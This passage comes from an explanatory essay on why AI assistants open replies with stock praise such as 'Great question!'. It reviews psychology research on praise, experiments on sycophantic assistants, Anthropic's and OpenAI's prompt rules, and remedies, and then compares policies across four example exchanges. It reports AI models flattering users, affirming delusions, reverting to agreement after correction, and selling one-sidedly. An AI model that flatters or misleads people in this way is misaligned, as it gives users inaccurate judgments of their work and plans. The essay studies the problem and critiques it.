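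Flattering language doesn't always entrench people's views either. Human Progress quotes the summary of an experiment in which 1,500 people took AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. The AI used flattering language and favoured reasons that supported people's initial leanings, yet on average its advice moved people away from those leanings. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite. This suggests that advice that includes some opposing reasons may help people even when it comes with compliments.

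Flattery might do more harm to people who use an assistant to improve their own work, since it could persuade them to stop too early. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised a piece of writing after getting feedback from an objective assistant, an ordinary one or one of two sycophantic ones. Users of the objective assistant added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 and 9 for users of the sycophantic ones. But users of the ordinary assistant also added only 9, and the quality of the final drafts did not differ detectably between the groups.

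### Praise of the person, the process and the result

Psychologists studied praise long before chatbots existed, mostly in children. In 1998 Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck published six experiments with American pupils of about ten or eleven. After the children solved some puzzles, the experimenter told them all that they had done very well. The experimenter also told some that they must be smart and others that they must have worked hard, but gave the rest no further praise. All the children then did badly on a much harder set.

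After that failure, the children praised for being smart enjoyed the puzzles less, wanted to continue less and did worse on a final set. Those praised for working hard did better, and those told only about their result generally fell in between. Mueller and Dweck argue that a child told she succeeded because she is smart must conclude, when she fails, that she isn't. Li and Bates repeated the procedure with Chinese children in 2019 and found little or no effect, so it is unclear how large the danger is.

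Jennifer Henderlong and Mark Lepper reviewed the wider research on praise in 2002. They thought praise can help a child's motivation if the child finds it sincere and if it points to causes the child can control, leaves the child feeling free, and sets standards the child can reach. Praise that fails these conditions may have no effect or do harm.

"Good question" praises a result. "You ask such good questions" would praise the person, and "You were right to check the units first" would praise the process. SYPR scores praise in the same three categories. Mueller and Dweck's findings suggest that "good question" is one of the less risky kinds of praise, because it doesn't attribute a fixed talent to anyone. But it tells people little they could use again unless it comes with a reason, as in exchange B.

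Praise for something very easy can sound like an insult. The psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer found that adults who see someone praised for succeeding at an easy task often infer that the person giving the praise thinks the other has little ability. SYPR relies on a similar idea, since it allows more praise for people from whom one expects less. An adult who reads "Great question! Canberra" might reasonably wonder whether the assistant expected little of them. This harm is minor, but praise can cause it even when the assistant isn't agreeing with anything.

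These findings may not apply to assistants. The children in these experiments heard from an adult at school about a test, while a user who reads a stock phrase on a screen may barely notice it. Du and colleagues suggest that AI praise raises people's confidence in their abilities at first, but that prolonged exposure may make them less reflective and less able to correct themselves. The worry is reasonable, but they offer it as theory, not as an experimental result.

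### Talking to people afterwards

Affirmation from a machine may also change what people expect from other people. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant, then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected to work harder to make that person understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already discussed it enough.

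The difference in expected effort was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic assistant would expect more effort about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

In the three-week experiment, users of the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, though they spent no less time with other people. Users of the neutral assistant felt that the people in their lives understood them better than the assistant did, by 0.56 points. For users of the sycophantic assistant, the difference was only 0.13 points. The researchers think these users were less satisfied because the assistant made them feel almost as well understood as their friends did.

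This study has a better comparison than the one about quarrels, because its neutral assistant neither supported nor criticised people, and all the assistants had the same instructions about tone. The effect therefore isn't due to friendliness in general, but praise may well have contributed, because a second step removed validating or affirming language from the neutral assistant's replies, which could include stock compliments. In a related experiment, the sycophantic assistant's biggest advantage was making people feel validated and recognised for their strengths.

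Saying "Good question" before a factual answer seems unlikely to produce any of this. In the three-week experiment, the researchers had people hold 12 long conversations on topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The phrase doesn't show that the assistant has understood anything about the user's life. GPT-4o's admirers seem to have noticed this too when they complained in August 2025 that the new compliments were superficial.

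### When a compliment carries a verdict

The defence treats praise and agreement as separate, and inside a model they largely are. In a conversation they can be hard to tell apart, because praise works as agreement whenever it is about the thing in dispute. When the assistant told the husband that announcing the pregnancy showed empathy, it praised him for the conduct that had upset his family. Nobody could accept that compliment and still think he had behaved badly.

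Exchange C is of this kind, although its user, a worried investor, has made no claim for the assistant to agree with. The investor wants to know whether the plan is careful or reckless, and praising them for taking the future seriously implies that it is careful. The experiments on quarrels are therefore more relevant to exchange C than to the other three, even though they were about apologies rather than money. They also suggest that a cooler tone would not have helped much.

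Nothing is in dispute in exchange A, and "Great question!" cannot make the user more confident that Canberra is the capital than the answer already does. The results on quarrels, politics and friendship therefore don't apply. The warmth experiments apply only if the training that produced the phrase also made the assistant more willing to agree with a user who says "I think it's Sydney". In that case, an assistant that had learned to agree without the compliment would have been no safer for the user.

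The assistant in exchange B praises the question and agrees with the user's suspicion that the proof has a gap. If the book does skip a step, both the praise and the agreement are deserved. If it doesn't, the harm comes from the false statement about the book, and the user would be just as wrong without the words "Good question".

None of these studies measured what people buy, so they don't cover Exchange D. But if the results of the experiment that separated facts from validation also hold for sales, a one-sided account of the shop's paid plan would persuade the customer more than the compliment before it. The compliment would mainly make the conversation pleasant enough to continue.

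## What assistants are told to say, and the alternatives

A company can reduce its assistant's compliments by retraining it or telling it to stop. Anthropic tried telling Claude to stop in May 2025, about a month after OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o.

### Anthropic's rule against openers

In 2024 Anthropic used system prompts to tell Claude to avoid filler phrases such as "Certainly!" and "Great!". In the last paragraph of the Claude 4 prompt, which Willison (2025) reproduces in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Anthropic told Claude never to start a reply by calling a question, idea or observation "good, great, fascinating, profound, excellent, or any other positive adjective". Willison remarks that people can often read a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do before its makers told it not to.

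Anyone can check whether Claude is following this rule by reading the first sentence of a reply. But the rule treats exchanges A and B alike. Claude would answer "Canberra" in one and "The book skips a step here" in the other, so the second user would lose a deserved compliment but no information about the proof. The rule also covers only the opening of a reply, and mainly restricts adjectives, so "You've put your finger on the problem" arguably complies with it, as does the more troubling compliment to the worried investor in exchange C.

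These prompts apply only to Anthropic's own website and apps. Other companies that build products on Claude write their own instructions, so the rule wouldn't have covered the shop's assistant in exchange D.

The rule lasted about six months. *Evolution of Claude's System Prompts* dates its removal to September 2025 for Claude Sonnet and November 2025 for Claude Opus, and reports that it had not returned by April 2026. An AI wrote this comparison, and the developer who posted it had not checked most of it, but the prompts Anthropic published for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in autumn 2025 do lack the rule. In those prompts, Anthropic asked for a "natural, warm, and empathetic" tone in casual and emotional conversations. The earlier prompt that banned the compliments included the same request, so Anthropic had evidently seen no conflict between warmth and the ban.

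The prompts give no reason for the removal. Anthropic later cut 80 per cent of the system prompt for Claude Code, its programming tool. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes an employee, Tariq Shihipar, as saying that the company's newest models work better with context than with hard rules. That cut came later and was to a different product, so it doesn't explain the removal of the rule on compliments.

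Anthropic still objects to flattery in general. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values it wants Claude to have and says Claude should not flatter people or be sycophantic. It also rules out white lies that many people consider kind, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. These honesty standards apply to sincere assertions, not to lines Claude writes for a character in a story. The constitution therefore doesn't settle the old dispute over "Great question! Canberra", which is a white lie if the compliment is a judgment but probably not if it is only a courtesy.

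### OpenAI's Model Spec and its styles

OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told its models not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. When users ask for criticism of their work, the models should give firm feedback rather than just praise. OpenAI evidently thought that the stock compliments it added in August 2025 were compatible with these instructions.

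In November, OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer again. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) includes four conversations to show how the new model differs from GPT-5, and the new model doesn't say "Good question" in any of them. The closest phrase is "Nice, nerd stat time" before an explanation of two baseball statistics, which is cheerful but hardly praises the user.

Another of the four contains much heavier praise. A user has spilled coffee before a meeting and worries that everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5.1 replies that the user stayed in the meeting, calls this competence and adds, "Most folks would crumble a bit." The user hadn't said how they coped, and most people would probably get through the meeting too. The compliment is kind and may be what the user wanted, but it is less accurate than many uses of "Good question". A company that counted only stock openers would miss this kind of praise.

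The same release gave users more control over tone, with eight styles to choose from, including Friendly, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI describes Friendly as "warm and chatty" and Efficient as "concise and plain". It also began testing separate settings for warmth, brevity and emojis, and a month later it introduced the controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

### Whether instructions work

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often current models open with stock praise. Coirault (2026), in *Pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?*, reports that many chatbots still answer even stupid questions with "excellente question" or something similar. This is a journalist's impression, but it suggests that the habit has persisted despite several attempts to stop it and isn't confined to English.

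Recent research on reducing sycophancy has mostly been about what assistants endorse. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (October 2026) compares several remedies on three models and two sets of test questions. The researchers measured each model's rate of sycophancy without any remedy, then how much each remedy lowered it. The table shows the reduction from applying the single best remedy to every case.

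| Model | Reduction in sycophancy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama | 22.6 to 28.0 |
| Qwen | 26.7 to 34.1 |
| GPT | 16.4 to 18.2 |

These are large reductions. The researchers conclude that for models that are weaker in several languages, gaps in competence limit further improvement more than the design of the remedy does. This makes sense, since a model that doesn't know the right answer has little basis for rejecting a wrong one suggested by a user.

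A simple instruction can also help. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article, describes a Georgia Institute of Technology simulation in which telling a model not merely to agree reduced replies that affirmed delusions by 73.8 per cent. This seems to be a relative reduction, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table. For example, a fall from 40 per cent of replies to about 10.5 per cent would be a relative reduction of 73.8 per cent but only 29.5 percentage points.

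Instructions may lose their effect during a long conversation. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) had models talk with simulated users who held delusional beliefs. When Luthra told a model partway through to be honest, it pushed back but was affirming the user again within a few turns. Luthra suspects that the model's own earlier affirmations outweighed the correction, but didn't test this. Most of the experiments used a single model. Anthropic also warned in its 2025 prompts that Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations, and sometimes added reminders to the end of a user's message.

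Users can also change how they ask. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found that turning a user's statement into a question reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. A student who is sure that a proof fails at line three might therefore get a more honest answer by asking "Is there a mistake in line three?" than by asking "Line three is wrong, isn't it?", regardless of her standing instructions.

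None of these studies tested an instruction not to compliment the user. A user who doesn't want compliments would probably do better to write "Don't comment on my questions before answering" than "Be honest with me", because the first makes it much clearer what counts as obeying. Models have become better at following rules of this kind. In another conversation that OpenAI chose to publish, a user asks for replies of exactly six words. GPT-5 writes six words and then adds two more paragraphs, while GPT-5.1 stops after six words.

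A blunt instruction against sycophancy has a drawback. According to *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), suppressing sycophancy can stop a model from changing its mind when it should. An instruction only about compliments is less likely to do this, because an assistant can drop "Great question!" without becoming more stubborn about the answer.

Developers can also address the causes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing the preference data used in training and the instructions given to AI judges, and adding safeguards to what an assistant remembers about each user. This is more work than adding a sentence to a prompt, but it would also change the model that the shop in exchange D and other companies build on.

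### Never praise

A ban on praising questions suits an assistant that can't reliably tell good questions from bad ones. Under the ban, the assistant can't mislead users about the quality of their questions, and its replies keep most of what makes them useful. The user in exchange B, for example, mainly needs to know that the book skips a step.

The main worry is that a ban would make the assistant colder towards people who need encouragement, such as anxious users and children. There is some evidence for this in the *FIGS* tests, where instructions that put accuracy first made most models less likely to validate users who deserved it. Those instructions were much broader than a rule about openers, though, and nobody seems to have tested whether removing "Good question" alone makes anxious or young users less willing to ask questions.

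Defenders of a ban can reply that reassurance doesn't require praise. "Lots of people get stuck here" may do more for an embarrassed beginner than "Great question!", and it is easier to say truthfully. Claude's 2025 prompts also included an instruction to keep the conversation friendly if Claude suspected the user was a minor. The defenders' reply works well for questions but less well for achievements. A five-year-old who has just worked out 5 + 5 deserves to hear "Well done", and an assistant that answered only "Correct" would be applying a sensible rule too rigidly.

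Anxious users also have the most to lose from empty praise. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of its research by Dubois and colleagues, describes sycophancy as especially risky in advice to vulnerable people. The investor in exchange C, for example, needs a kind answer that doesn't talk them out of their worry about the share.

### Praise as a courtesy

The second policy is to let the assistant say "good question" out of politeness, whatever the question. Its defenders can point out that some people found the first version of GPT-5 curt, and that little is at stake in most conversations. A company that follows this policy doesn't have to pretend that its assistant has assessed the question. But some users will still take the phrase as a judgment of their question, and others will learn to skip it or grow tired of it.

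The obvious alternative is a courtesy that doesn't grade anybody, such as "Happy to help". Anthropic has at times objected even to this sort of phrase. In 2024 it told Claude to leave out "Of course!", and *Evolution of Claude's System Prompts* reports that it later told Claude Sonnet 4.6 never to thank people merely for reaching out. That may be too strict. A short neutral greeting at the start of a conversation provides nearly all the politeness used to defend "Good question", so it is hard to see why the courtesy has to be a compliment.

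### Praise only when it is warranted, and say why

An assistant could instead praise only the questions that deserve it and say why. Users would then learn which of their questions were good and what made them good. For example, "You've found a real gap, because the book never shows that x isn't zero" is more useful than "Good question" or no praise.

This requires a model that can judge merit, and the evidence that models can do so is mixed. In tests by Vennemeyer and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was much worse than their own measure at judging excessive praise. But their measure used a supplied score for the quality of each contribution, and no such score exists for most of the questions people ask an assistant.

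Luthra's models correctly criticised claims presented on their own, but affirmed the same claims in conversation. A company could therefore have a separate copy of the model assess the question without the rest of the conversation. It would have to choose this judge carefully, because the AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested tended to favour sycophantic replies.

Asking for a reason doesn't guarantee good judgment either. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised the meaningless sentence about "a jumble of balance" in the test by Vennemeyer and colleagues, it called the tension between "jumble" and "balance" "genuinely interesting". The user has to be able to check the reason, as in exchange B, and few people could check whether a tension is interesting.

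The model's judgment doesn't have to be perfect, however. How sure it should be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the question is good, b the benefit of a deserved compliment and c the harm of an undeserved one. Praise does more good than harm on average if:

p × b > (1 − p) × c

which is the same as:

p > c / (b + c)

If an undeserved compliment does as much harm as a deserved one does good, the assistant should praise a question whenever it thinks the question is more likely good than not. If the harm is nine times the benefit, as it might be for someone about to risk their savings, the assistant should praise only when it is more than 90 per cent sure. The first two policies are extreme cases of this rule. People who would allow the phrase everywhere think the harm is close to zero compared with the benefit. People who would ban it think the harm is so large,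 or the model's judgment so poor, that the model will hardly ever be sure enough.

Selective praise can also lead users to take its absence as criticism, but this matters much less if compliments are rare. Suppose that 50 of a user's 100 questions are good, and that the assistant praises four of the good ones and no others. Of the 96 questions it doesn't praise, 46 are good, so a question without a compliment still has about a 48 per cent chance of being good, compared with 50 per cent overall.

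### Let the user choose

Since people disagree about whether they like compliments, it seems reasonable to let each person decide. Users can pick Efficient if they find "Great question!" grating, or Friendly if they find bare answers unfriendly. Altman thought this was the real solution in August 2025, and for tone, he was probably right.

Critics will object that people may choose what pleases them over what helps them. In a 2026 experiment by Hall and Hart, which Lee describes, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more than the challenging one and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed messages. The popular model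 had much the same effects as the validating one.

The experiment suggests that many people would choose the most agreeable style if offered several, although the participants didn't choose their chatbot, and feeling that they had learned something doesn't mean they had. Defenders can fairly answer that people have a right to make that choice. An adult who has just had a quarrel may want comfort rather than a lesson.

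A user who chooses a warm style has consented to warmth but not to inaccurate praise, just as a patient who asks for a gentle doctor hasn't agreed to an overly optimistic diagnosis. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, training for warmth made assistants agree with mistakes more often. If choosing a warmer style has the same effect, users can consent to that only if the company tells them about it.

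Many users don't choose a tone. OpenAI made GPT-5.1 "warmer by default", and after a short transition it was the only default model, so people who left their settings alone got the extra warmth. Users who do choose may not foresee where the setting will apply. When a user asks for a certain tone, ChatGPT can offer to save that preference for all their chats. Someone who wanted kindness after a bad day could get the same manner a week later when asking about their savings.

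A fairly simple solution is for companies to let users decide how the assistant greets them and how chatty it is, but hold it to one standard whenever it evaluates their work, plans or questions. Responses in the Friendly and Efficient styles would then be worded differently but give the same evaluation.

### The four exchanges rewritten

The replies below show how each policy would change the four exchanges. The last column assumes that users choose only the tone.

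| Exchange | Never praise | Praise as a courtesy | Praise when warranted, with the reason | User chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the capital of Australia | "Canberra." | "Good question! Canberra." | "Canberra." | Friendly: "Happy to help! It's Canberra." Efficient: "Canberra." |
| B: a gap in a proof | "The book skips a step here." | "Good question, the book skips a step here." | "You've found a real gap. The book never shows that x isn't zero." | Either style names the gap |
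| C: all savings in one share | "One share can lose most of its value, and your savings would go with it." | "Good question. One share can lose most of its value, and your savings would go with it." | "You were right to ask before buying. One share can lose most of its value." | Either style gives the same warning |
| D: a shop's assistant | "The paid plan has no file limit." | "Good question! The paid plan has no file limit." | "You're right to check the file limit, because it's the main difference between our plans. The paid plan has none." | The customer's setting applies, not the shop's |

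In exchange C, "Good question" is better than the original compliment because it doesn't comment on the investor's character, so it is less likely to make a risky plan look prudent. All the rewritten replies also include a warning about the share, which matters more than how they begin. *Evolution of Claude's System Prompts* quotes an instruction to Claude to avoid confident recommendations on matters such as whether to make a trade, and to give people the facts they need to decide for themselves. Following that instruction would probably protect the investor better than any rule about compliments.

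Exchange D is harder to repair. The reply in the fourth column is accurate, and the customer can check the reason given for its praise, but the shop could still have included the praise to help the sale. If the free plan's limit is high enough for this customer, the assistant should tell them so, with or without a compliment.
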